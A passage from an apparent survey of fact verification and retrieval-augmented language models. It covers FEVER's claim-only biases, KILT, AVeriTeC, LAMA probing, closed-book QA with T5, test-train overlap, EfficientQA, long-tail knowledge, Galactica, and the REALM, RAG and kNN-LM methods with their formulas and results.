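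The FEVER score does not remove this weakness. It requires a system to return the right sentences, but the retriever can find those while the inference model picks the label from a phrase in the claim like "did not". A correct verdict with correct evidence therefore doesn't show that the model used the evidence.

Schuster and colleagues built a test to separate the two. They started from a FEVER pair, such as the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and a sentence about his years at Plato's Academy there, then wrote an opposite pair, with the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and an invented sentence in which he never went. Each sentence supports its own claim and refutes the other, which gives four pairs. "Did not" occurs as often with "supported" as with "refuted", so a model that ignores the evidence can only guess. To label all four pairs correctly, a model must also set aside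 any prior knowledge of Aristotle.

BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3 percent on the new pairs, and that of UNC-NLP's classifier fell from 81.8 to 58.7, when guessing would give 50. Schuster and colleagues then gave extra weight in training to claims that contained a give-away phrase but had a different label from the one it suggested. This raised BERT to 61.6 percent on the new pairs but lowered its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by 1.6 points. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained a claim-only model to capture the bias and used it to steer the main model away from the same cues, which improved accuracy on the new pairs by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 66.3 percent for that method on the new pairs, still about 18 points below its accuracy on FEVER itself.

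Other datasets have the problem to different degrees. On *AmbiFC* (2021), a claim-only model chose correctly between supported and refuted 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.6 percent for always choosing the more common label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) traced FEVER's bias to its invented claims, and found that collections of real claims had their own bias, which reflected political viewpoints.

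### One Wikipedia for many tasks

By 2020 researchers had separate datasets for answering questions, checking claims and holding informed conversations, most of them tied to different copies of Wikipedia. Comparing methods across tasks therefore required several indexes of nearly the same encyclopedia. For *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) moved eleven datasets for five tasks onto a single copy of 5.9 million articles from 1 August 2019. They searched the new copy for each item's evidence and dropped test items whose evidence no longer matched closely, about 18 percent on average.

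KILT extended FEVER's rule to all five tasks. A system earns points for an answer only if it ranks every page of evidence above all other pages. The table shows the effect on BART, a language model from Facebook that writes its answers, first alone and then with passages from DPR. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for dialogue, where they measure word overlap with a person's reply.

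| Dataset | BART alone | BART with DPR | BART with DPR, right pages required |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 78.9 | 86.7 | 47.7 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | 32.4 | 58.6 | 31.4 |
| HotpotQA (two-page questions) | 15.4 | 25.2 | 2.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | 12.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |

Retrieval nearly doubled BART's accuracy on the two ordinary question sets but added only 8 points on FEVER. KILT leaves out claims that Wikipedia can't settle, so BART had only two labels to choose from, and the give-away phrases probably helped it as they had helped BERT. The omission also means that KILT's FEVER scores can't be compared with the original ones. Bekoulis and colleagues' review lists 86.74 as the best FEVER score so far, but this is BART's label accuracy on KILT, a measure that doesn't require evidence.

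The measure in the last column can be too strict. If a question needs one page and the right page comes second, the system scores zero, even if BART took the answer from that page. The page ranked first may contain the same fact, although Petroni and colleagues paid people to look for such alternative pages for two of the datasets. The measure can also be too lenient because, as they acknowledged, the pages could come from a different system than the one that produced the answer, and this is hard to detect. AskMSR's supporting documents at TREC had also come from a separate search.

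Training one DPR model on all of KILT's data greatly improved retrieval. The model ranked the right pages first for 74.5 percent of FEVER claims, up from 55.3 percent, and for 80.9 percent of the questions in a set about facts such as where a person studied, up from 29.0 percent. No retriever was best on every dataset.

### Real claims and evidence from the web

FEVER's successors used harder claims, harder evidence or both. In a second competition, held in 2019, participants wrote claims meant to fool existing systems, according to *CFEVER* (2024). SciFact (Wadden et al., 2020) applied verification to scientific claims. *FEVEROUS* (2021) added table cells to the evidence, and its baseline scored only 0.18 out of 1.

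*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 real-world claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked. Annotators gathered evidence from the web and recorded it as questions with answers. The evidence had to be available before the claim was made, so that a system could not rely on a later fact-check.

AVeriTeC has a fourth label, for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. FEVER's three labels don't fit such claims well. In 2020, for example, the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Annual emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, which supports the claim, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4 percent in 2018.

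Evidence makes a clear difference on these claims. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 53.2 percent of *AVeriTeC*'s development set correctly without evidence. Labelling every claim as refuted would have been right 61 percent of the time. InFact, a system that used the same model with web documents, reached 72.4 percent.

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to check 1,000 new claims. Fact-checkers often have little money, so every system had to run on one graphics processor, use models with public weights and take no more than a minute per claim on average. For each claim, the organisers supplied about a thousand web addresses, including the annotators' sources and pages found with deliberately misleading searches.

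Scoring such evidence is difficult, because two people can settle the same claim with different pages. The 2024 competition had compared the words of a system's evidence with the annotators', which gave poor agreement with human judges. In 2025 a language model split the annotators' evidence into single facts and measured

recall = annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports / all of the annotators' facts

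A verdict counted only if recall passed a threshold. This measure tolerates different wording, but it can still penalize a system that settles the claim with different facts. Switching to it also changed the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reprints both sets of scores. The winner scored 0.33 under the new measure and 0.41 under the old one, while a team called EFC had the best old score, 0.49, but came fifth under the new measure with 0.20.

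The 2026 competition used claims that combine text with images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that the winner, HUMANE, scored 0.5455 and the baseline 0.1136. HUMANE's score was higher than the 2025 winner's, but this doesn't show progress, because the claims were different and teams could now use commercial models. HUMANE's lead over the second team came to three of the 352 test claims. The automatic judge of evidence agreed poorly with people. Its ratings of how completely the evidence covered the annotators' evidence had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For HUMANE's evidence alone, the judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.06.

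Seven years after Schuster and colleagues' work, Cao and colleagues still could not tell whether HUMANE's answers came from the retrieved pages or the model's weights, because the model wrote its questions and answers in one step. They compared claims from before and after January 2025, when the training data ended for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model HUMANE used. A system that relied on memory should do worse on the later claims, but HUMANE scored 0.73 on them and 0.53 on the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues suspected that evidence about recent events is easier to find. There were only 22 later claims, too few to settle the question.

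The systems did worst on claims that could not be settled from the evidence. HUMANE scored zero on claims labeled "not enough evidence", and the baseline had the best score, 0.19. Only about 20 test claims had that label, so the exact figures mean little, but every team's score was close to zero. Cao and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the small number of cases and partly to current models' difficulty with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

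## Knowledge in the weights or in an external store

BERT may have learned some of FEVER's facts during its earlier training on Wikipedia. If a language model has stored much of Wikipedia's content, a question-answering system might not need to search Wikipedia. From 2019 to 2021, researchers argued over whether a model's weights could replace an external store. Those who thought so argued that language models must have stored facts because they complete factual sentences correctly, that they can use those facts to answer ordinary questions, and that they store more as they grow, so a large enough model would eventually store enough.

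### Completing factual sentences

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) compared language models with knowledge bases. A knowledge base is a database of facts, such as Wikidata, that usually stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Dante, born in, Florence). Engineers build one from text automatically by chaining programs that find names, work out who or what each name refers to, and extract the relations between them. These programs often need labelled training data, and an error in one carries over into the next. The language model BERT needed no labelled data, and anyone can query it with a sentence.

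Petroni and colleagues turned each fact into a sentence with its object left blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 words as possible fillers, and they counted the fact as known if the right word came first. Their test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), has about 51,000 facts, all with one-word answers. Most relations have a single handwritten template.

The largest part of LAMA is a set of 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations. BERT's larger version, with 340 million weights and no further training, completed 32.3 percent of them correctly. A program that extracts facts from text scored 33.8 percent, but Petroni and colleagues had given it sentences stating the facts and helped it match the names. BERT did best on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, with 74.5 percent. It scored 24.3 percent on relations where both sides can have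 several partners, such as diplomatic ties between countries. On 305 SQuAD questions rewritten as sentences, BERT scored 17.4 percent, while DrQA, which could search Wikipedia, scored 37.5 percent.

Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent on the Wikidata facts, about ten points below BERT. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences that connect them.

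### Answering questions without documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, 2020) tested the other two premises with T5, the Google model that Fusion-in-Decoder later used as its reader. T5 had learned to fill in gaps in web text. The researchers trained it further on question-answer pairs, without documents, and then tested it on new questions. The table compares its exact match scores with those of systems that search Wikipedia. For Lee and colleagues, it shows the better result on each dataset, from ORQA on Natural Questions and BM25 on TriviaQA.

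| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million weights | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 42.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, extra training | 34.8 | 51.0 |
| Lee and colleagues' best (searches Wikipedia) | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| DPR (searches Wikipedia) | 41.5 | 57.9 |

The extra training hid names and dates in Wikipedia sentences and had T5 restore them, which focused the training on facts. With it, the largest T5 beat Lee and colleagues' results on both datasets without searching, though it stayed behind DPR. Each increase in size raised the scores, but fifty times as many weights added only 6.7 points on Natural Questions, compared with 18.5 on TriviaQA.

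Exact match also undercounts correct answers that a model writes in its own words. When asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, T5 gave Kate Mulgrew's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, and the scoring program marked it wrong. Roberts and colleagues examined 150 answers marked wrong and judged that only 62 percent of them actually were. After correcting for this and dropping unanswerable questions, they estimated T5's accuracy on Natural Questions at 57.8 percent. They thought such a correction would also raise the scores of systems that search, but by less.

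### Guessing the object of a sentence

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) quickly challenged the premise that a correct completion reveals a stored fact. They inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences and found that BERT's first choice for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" was "fly". For Wikidata relations in which many subjects share an object, negation left BERT's first choice unchanged 45 percent of the time, and most of the other models they tested did worse.

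Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of the sentence. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". When the added word was a plausible wrong answer, BERT got only about 40 percent right of the facts about many-to-one relations that it had previously completed correctly. A random word lowered accuracy much less. They concluded that BERT mostly matches a sentence to similar sentences from its training, and "Birds cannot" is very similar to "Birds can".

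BERT can learn negation, however. They trained a small BERT on an artificial set of positive and negative statements, and it got about 20 percent right on statements it had not seen. After further training on statements labelled true or false, it got all of them right. Predicting missing words had not been enough to teach it negation. The original model may still have stored the fact about birds, but a correct completion is weak evidence that it had.

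Many of LAMA's answers could also be guessed from names. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed in *E-BERT* that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They removed questions whose answer appeared in the subject's name, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch", and questions about people whose names suggested the answer to BERT. The smaller BERT's score on LAMA's factual questions fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent. Some of the removed facts may well have been in its weights, but answering those questions correctly couldn't show that they were.

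LAMA scores also depended on the wording of the template. Petroni and colleagues had argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better template might draw out more facts. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that templates with higher scores often described the relation less accurately. For the place where a person worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0 percent and "x was born in y" scored 40.3 percent. The second template led BERT to predict cities that happened to be common answers in LAMA.

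They then built a dataset with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurred equally often. BERT-large scored 30.4 percent on LAMA and 16.5 percent on the new dataset. Its five most frequent answers per relation made up 52 percent of its predictions on the new dataset, although the five most frequent correct answers covered only 8 percent of the questions. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) showed that static embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, answered such queries as well as BERT when the search considered only answers of the right type.

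LAMA's creators had meanwhile combined BERT with an ordinary search system, without extra training, in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020). According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), this significantly raised BERT's LAMA scores. Cao and colleagues found that added text helped mainly when it contained the answer or gave it away indirectly. Such text leaks the answer in a test of what the weights hold, but a reader model is meant to find answers in text.

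### Test questions that repeat training questions

T5's results on ordinary questions had a different weakness, because T5 trained on thousands of questions from the same datasets. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets and found that about 30 percent had a near-duplicate in the training questions. For example, Natural Questions had the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

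They then scored published systems separately on repeated questions, on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and on questions where neither had. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

| System | All | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
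| Copy answer of most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

T5 did better than either retrieval system on repeated questions and far worse on new ones. BART, the smaller closed-book model, did no better overall than a program that looked up the most similar training question and copied its answer. Much of the models' apparent recall of facts from web text was therefore memory of the training questions and their answers.

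The retrieval systems lost accuracy on new questions too, so the overlap had inflated their scores. Questions with new answers also tend to be about less common things, which makes them harder for any system. But Fusion-in-Decoder's lead over T5 grew from about 15 points on all questions to 25 on entirely new ones.

### What a knowledge base has to do

Even a model that passed all these tests would lack some things people expect of a knowledge base, and LAMA measures none of them.

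People can look up Paris in a knowledge base and see every fact recorded about it, or see that a fact is missing. A language model instead ranks every word in its vocabulary as a way to fill any blank in a sentence. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build knowledge bases, gives the example "Paris is located on the banks of the ___". The models of the time correctly put the Seine first, followed by the Loire, the Danube and the Mississippi, but the ranking doesn't show that only the first answer is true.

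People can also correct a knowledge base by changing a single entry. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to update or remove a particular fact in T5, or even to ensure that training would store it.

Finally, a knowledge base can record the source of each fact, while T5 spreads its knowledge across billions of weights. T5 also hallucinated when it lacked a fact. Asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, it answered "confetti", and nothing marked this answer as less reliable than its correct ones.

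These shortcomings were a reason to combine the two kinds of storage. REALM and RAG did so in 2020 by training a language model together with a retriever.

### EfficientQA

Closed-book models seemed more compact, since T5 needs only its weights, while DPR has to store Wikipedia and its passage vectors as well as its models. EfficientQA, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020, tested whether they were. The organisers measured everything on disk, including code, weights and stored text. Teams could compete without a size limit, under 6 GiB, under 500 MiB, or for the smallest system that answered at least 25 percent of the questions correctly. The questions were new but similar in kind to those in Natural Questions.

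Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) reported in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that all the winning systems used retrieval. The best system under 6 GiB scored 53.3 percent, just below the 54.0 percent scored by the best system of any size. The organisers' closed-book T5, which had 3 billion weights and took up 5.65 GB, scored 28 percent. The best system under 500 MiB scored 33.4 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for a small T5.

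The winning 6 GiB system, from Facebook, saved space by discarding unpromising Wikipedia articles, which left 18.8 million of 26 million passages. It also cut each passage vector from 768 numbers to 256 and stored each number in 2 bits. Another team left out passages from pages with fewer than 40 views a month and lost no accuracy, so those passages were of little use for answering the questions people type into a search engine.

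The winner of the smallest-size track took up 29 MB, about a two-hundredth of the space of the T5 baseline, and scored 26.8 percent. It stored questions with their answers instead of articles, and it answered a new question by returning the answer to the closest stored one. Lewis and colleagues' copying program had scored 26.7 percent on Natural Questions in much the same way, so this track may have rewarded memory of common questions more than knowledge of the world. In the track for systems under 500 MiB, human judges reversed the top two places. They rated 42.2 percent of answers definitely correct for a system that read passages, and 39.4 percent for a larger version of the question-matching system.

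The comparison was uneven because the only closed-book systems in the published results were the organisers' baselines, while the retrieval systems came from teams trying to win. Even so, a difference in effort alone is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap between systems of the same size.

### Common facts and rare ones

By 2022, researchers were asking which facts a model's weights hold. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. This is a rough measure, since only a third of a sample of 300 such documents contained enough to answer the question. Still, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights,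 answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with about ten thousand.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who had answered Natural Questions with the text in front of them were most accurate on questions with few relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, leaving out the documents relevant to a sample of questions the second time. Its accuracy then fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents were causing the correct answers.

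Recall of rare facts improved very slowly as models grew. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need about a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM, to reach competitive accuracy. Such a long extrapolation can't be precise. More text would not help much either, since datasets that developers collected from the web in different ways had little coverage of the same facts.

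*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) studied the same problem through a property of the question, which a system can act on. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions written from Wikidata facts and measures a fact's popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15 and 16 percent, and GPT-3's davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 19. Nearly all the gains from size were on questions about popular subjects, so the third premise of the case for weights was mostly wrong for other subjects.

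With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, a model of 2.7 billion weights beat davinci-003 using only its weights. Davinci-003 also improved with a paragraph, but by only 7 points, because retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17 percent of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10 percent. When retrieval made the answer wrong, the paragraph contained the correct answer only 14 percent of the time, against 42 percent across all questions. Much like BERT after "Talk?", the model gave wrong answers when shown misleading text, even though it could have answered correctly without it.

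The remedy, called adaptive retrieval, was to search only for less popular subjects and use the weights for the rest. Each relation had its own popularity threshold, chosen on a separate set of questions. The best version scored 46.5 percent on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike, and adaptive retrieval could halve the cost of using GPT-3. Small models gained little because their weights were rarely more reliable than a search.

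PopQA's questions come from templates, so results may differ on ordinary questions. Page views only approximate how often the web mentions a subject. A system also needs a retriever that works for obscure subjects. BM25 did better than a dense retriever on the least popular ones, as Sciavolino and colleagues had found with questions about birthplaces.

### Galactica

Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022, seemed to show that a model could cite sources from its weights after all. It was a language model for science with up to 120 billion weights, and its training text included tens of millions of papers, textbooks and lecture notes. Its developers marked the citations in this text with special symbols, so the model learned to predict references like any other words and could write them from memory. In the developers' own tests, Galactica named the right paper more often than search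 systems did, and larger versions were more accurate.

Meta took down the public demonstration after three days. Users had found that the model cited papers that did not exist, sometimes under the names of real researchers, and that it would write an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space as fluently as one on proteins. Meta had warned in its notes that the model did well on heavily cited subjects and was more likely to hallucinate on others, which is consistent with the PopQA results.

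Galactica could do well on citation tests and still invent papers because the tests used passages that really did cite a paper, often a well-known one, while users could ask for references on anything. A retriever may return the wrong paper, but that paper is at least in its collection. Galactica generated its references by the same process as the claims they were meant to support, so they were not independent evidence. To find out whether a reference was real, a person had to look it up in an external store, such as a catalogue.

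### Closed-book recall in 2025 and 2026

Models have grown much larger since BLOOM, and they recall more. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that GPT-4.5, then its largest model, answered 62.5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA correctly without searching, up from 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI picked partly because earlier models got them wrong, so models score lower on it than they would on everyday questions. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's size, so the gain cannot be checked against Kandpal and colleagues' line.

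*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, found that larger models had improved on average but still made errors on infrequent, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. GPT-4.5 answered 37.1 percent of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly and declined to answer almost none.

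## Training retrieval and the language model together

Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR's retriever first, on questions each paired with a correct passage, and its reader afterwards, so the reader's errors were not used to train the retriever. In joint training, the retriever learns from the language model's prediction error. Training raises a document's score for an input if the document makes the correct words more probable and lowers it if the document makes them less probable.

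Joint training needs no labelled passages, so it can use ordinary text instead of questions. ORQA had already trained its retriever through the final answers, but only on question-answer pairs and with a fixed index. From 2020, researchers brought retrieval into pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, before the shorter fine-tuning for a particular task.

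### The shared formula

Let x be the input, such as a question or a sentence with a gap, y the correct output, and z a document. Imagine a system that draws one document at random, using the retriever's probabilities, and then predicts the output from x and that document. The probability of drawing z and then producing y is p(z|x) × p(y|x,z). Since the system draws exactly one document, the total probability of y is the sum over all of them:

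p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The probability of an output y given an input x is the sum, over documents z, of p(z|x) times p(y|x,z), which is called marginalising over z. The retriever computes p(z|x) and the reader computes p(y|x,z), so training that raises p(y|x) adjusts both. The retriever scores documents as DPR does, and a softmax over the scores of all documents gives p(z|x). Running the reader on millions of documents for every example is impractical, so the sum covers only the few with the highest scores.

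Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, worked out how a training step changes each document's score. The direction and size of the push are

r(z) = [ p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) − 1 ] × p(z|x)

Training raises a document's score if the reader does better with that document than it does on average, and lowers the score if the reader does worse.

As an example with invented probabilities, take the sentence "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", where the hidden word is "pound". The retriever gives a probability of 0.4 to a page on sterling and 0.6 to a page on the British monarchy. The reader gives "pound" a probability of 0.9 with the sterling page and 0.1 with the monarchy page. Then

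p(y|x) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

r(sterling) = (0.9 / 0.42 − 1) × 0.4 = +0.46

r(monarchy) = (0.1 / 0.42 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.46

Training raises the sterling page's score even though the retriever had ranked it below the monarchy page. If training moved each score by exactly r, the sterling page's probability would rise from 0.4 to 0.62, and the probability of "pound" from 0.42 to 0.60. A real step is smaller, and because it changes the encoders' weights, it also shifts the scores of other passages. The same step trains the reader, with the sterling page counting six times as much as the monarchy page.

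The retriever learns nothing if the documents don't change the reader's predictions. If the reader had given "pound" a probability of 0.5 with either page, r would be zero for both. The formula raises a document's score for making the training text more probable, whether or not the document is true. If many pages repeat a misconception, a document that repeats it too will score higher because it helps to predict them.

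### REALM

REALM (Retrieval-Augmented Language Model pre-training), from Google Research, builds on BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. For each sentence with hidden words, a retriever finds passages in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into about 13 million pieces. A reader joins the sentence to each passage separately and predicts the hidden words, and REALM combines the predictions.

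Every training step changes the passage encoder, which puts the stored vectors slightly out of date. Guu and colleagues therefore trained the model in one program while another re-encoded all the passages with a recent copy of the weights, producing a new index about every 500 steps. The training program used the index only to choose candidate passages, then recalculated their scores with the current weights. Refreshing the index 30 times less often lowered exact match on the Natural Questions development set from 38.2 to 28.7 percent.

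REALM hid names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", because predicting a word like "of" takes only grammar and gives the retriever little to learn from. This gave 38.2 percent accuracy on Natural Questions, against 32.3 percent for hiding words at random. The candidates included an empty document for hidden words that can be predicted without outside knowledge. REALM excluded the passage that a sentence came from, since it contains the hidden words and the retriever would have learned to look for exact copies. An untrained retriever returns unrelated passages, and the language model would learn to ignore them all, so REALM first trained the retriever on ORQA's inverse cloze task.

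One example in the REALM paper is a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle can be drawn with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a "Fermat" prime. With "Fermat" hidden, BERT gave the word a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. REALM retrieved a passage on the polygon with 257 sides, which mentions that 257 is a Fermat prime, and with that passage the reader gave the word a probability of almost 1. The probability over all eight candidate documents was 0.129, because the retriever also gave weight to other documents.

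After fine-tuning on questions, REALM scored 40.4 percent on Natural Questions. ORQA, with the same fine-tuning, had scored 33.3, and the largest T5, with more than 30 times as many weights as REALM, had scored about 35. Pre-training had improved both REALM's retriever and its reader, but the retriever more. When Guu and colleagues tested the two separately on the development set, REALM's retriever with an ordinary BERT reader scored 37.4, and REALM's reader with ORQA's retriever scored 35.3, compared with 38.2 for both REALM parts together and 31.3 for neither. Before any training on questions, the top five passages from REALM's retriever contained the answer for 38.5 percent of questions, up from 13.9 percent for ORQA's starting retriever.

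REALM's design could probably have scored higher than 40.4. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes later experiments with larger batches, exact vector search, more documents for the reader and human labels for evidence, which showed that REALM's fine-tuning had been insufficient.

Guu and colleagues also tried replacing the store after training. REALM could not fill the gap in "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver" using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which had no page on the company. With a January 2020 copy, the same model ranked "Lawrence" first. But when asked for the prime minister of the United Kingdom, it answered "Thatcher" with either copy. They suggested this might be because Wikipedia mentions her so often. The reader had stored some facts in its weights during training, and the new pages did not always override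 them.

### RAG

REALM copied its answers from passages, as DPR's reader did. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG, a system designed to write any kind of text. RAG combined DPR with BART, which had about 400 million weights, and searched the same 21 million Wikipedia passages as DPR.

RAG trained the retriever and language model together less extensively than REALM did. It trained them jointly only during fine-tuning, updating BART and the question encoder but keeping the passage encoder fixed, so the index never needed rebuilding. RAG also started with DPR's retriever, which had already been trained on questions with labelled passages.

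RAG came in two variants. RAG-Sequence assumes that one document is responsible for the whole output, while RAG-Token lets each token draw on a different document:

RAG-Sequence: p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) × Π_i p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

RAG-Token: p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token, Π means multiplying over the tokens, and z runs over the top documents only. Suppose an output has two tokens and the retriever gives two documents a probability of 0.5 each. Given one document, the first token has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Given the other document, these probabilities are reversed. RAG-Sequence gives the output a probability of 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09. RAG-Token averages over the documents for each token, so each token has a probability of 0.5 and the output has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. RAG-Token therefore gives a higher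 probability to text that combines the two documents.

When RAG-Token generated a trivia clue about Hemingway, it drew mainly on a document that mentions *A Farewell to Arms* while writing that title, then switched to another document for *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the choice of document hardly mattered. BART without retrieval could also complete "The Sun" correctly, so the title was already stored in its weights, and the document prompted the model to produce it.

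On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5 percent, 3 points above DPR and 4 above REALM, though on TriviaQA it was about a point behind DPR. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer to a Natural Questions question, RAG was still right 11.8 percent of the time, while a reader that copies its answers from the documents would have got none right. On FEVER, it chose the right label for 72.5 percent of claims, against 64.0 for BART and 76.8 for the best specialised system. It was trained on claims and labels, without FEVER's evidence, yet for 71 percent of claims its top document came from an article that the annotators had used.

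Joint training accounted for only part of these gains. RAG-Sequence scored 41.2 on the Natural Questions development set with DPR's retriever fixed, and training the question encoder raised that to 44.0. On FEVER, a fixed BM25 retriever did slightly better than the trained one, 75.1 to 74.5, probably because FEVER's claims name the people and things they are about.

To test whether retrieval made BART's writing more accurate, Lewis and colleagues had BART and RAG-Token write *Jeopardy!*-style clues for the same answers. Raters compared 452 pairs of clues without knowing which system had written which, and could look things up online. A clue was factual if trusted outside sources could corroborate it. The raters judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7 percent of pairs and BART's in 7.1 percent. They rated both clues good in 11.7 percent and both poor in 17.7 percent, and reached no majority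 in the remaining fifth.

BART's mistakes were often obvious. It described the *Divine Comedy* as having three parts, "the Inferno, the Purgatorio & the Purgatorio", while RAG-Sequence named all three correctly. The ratings are good evidence that retrieval helped a model of BART's size write accurate clues, but they don't measure how often either model made false statements. Writing clues about a named subject also suits retrieval well, because the name is a good search query.

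In early experiments on story writing, RAG's retriever began to return the same documents for every input, BART learned to ignore them, and RAG performed no better than BART alone. This is the case in which r is zero for every document. Lewis and colleagues suggested that this happened because such tasks depend less clearly on facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a weaker training signal.

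The term RAG now has a wider meaning, which leaves out the training that connected the original system's two parts. Tang and colleagues define RAG as coupling a frozen language model, which gets no further training, with external knowledge that people can update.

### kNN-LM

Some months before REALM, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, had shown that a language model could gain from an external store with no further training at all. Their method, kNN-LM, takes its name from the k nearest neighbours that it looks up. It runs a finished language model over a collection of text and records, at each position, the model's internal vector and the token that came next. When the model later has to predict a token, kNN-LM finds the stored vectors closest to the current one. The tokens that followed them, weighted by closeness, form a second prediction,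 which it mixes with the model's own:

p(token) = λ × p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(token)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.2 after "Dante was born in", and the neighbours give it 0.8. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The model's weights and its way of comparing texts stay fixed, so its errors never improve the search.

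Khandelwal and colleagues tested kNN-LM on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It reached a perplexity of 15.79, a record at the time and 2.9 points lower than the language model alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict, so lower is better. kNN-LM helped most with rare patterns, including facts.

The store held the same text that the model had trained on, so the gain did not come from new information. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining two of the model's own internal representations recovered 55 percent of the gain without retrieval. Approximate search also worked better than exact search, possibly because it kept the method from relying too closely on particular neighbours. A lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model has looked up a fact.

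### RETRO

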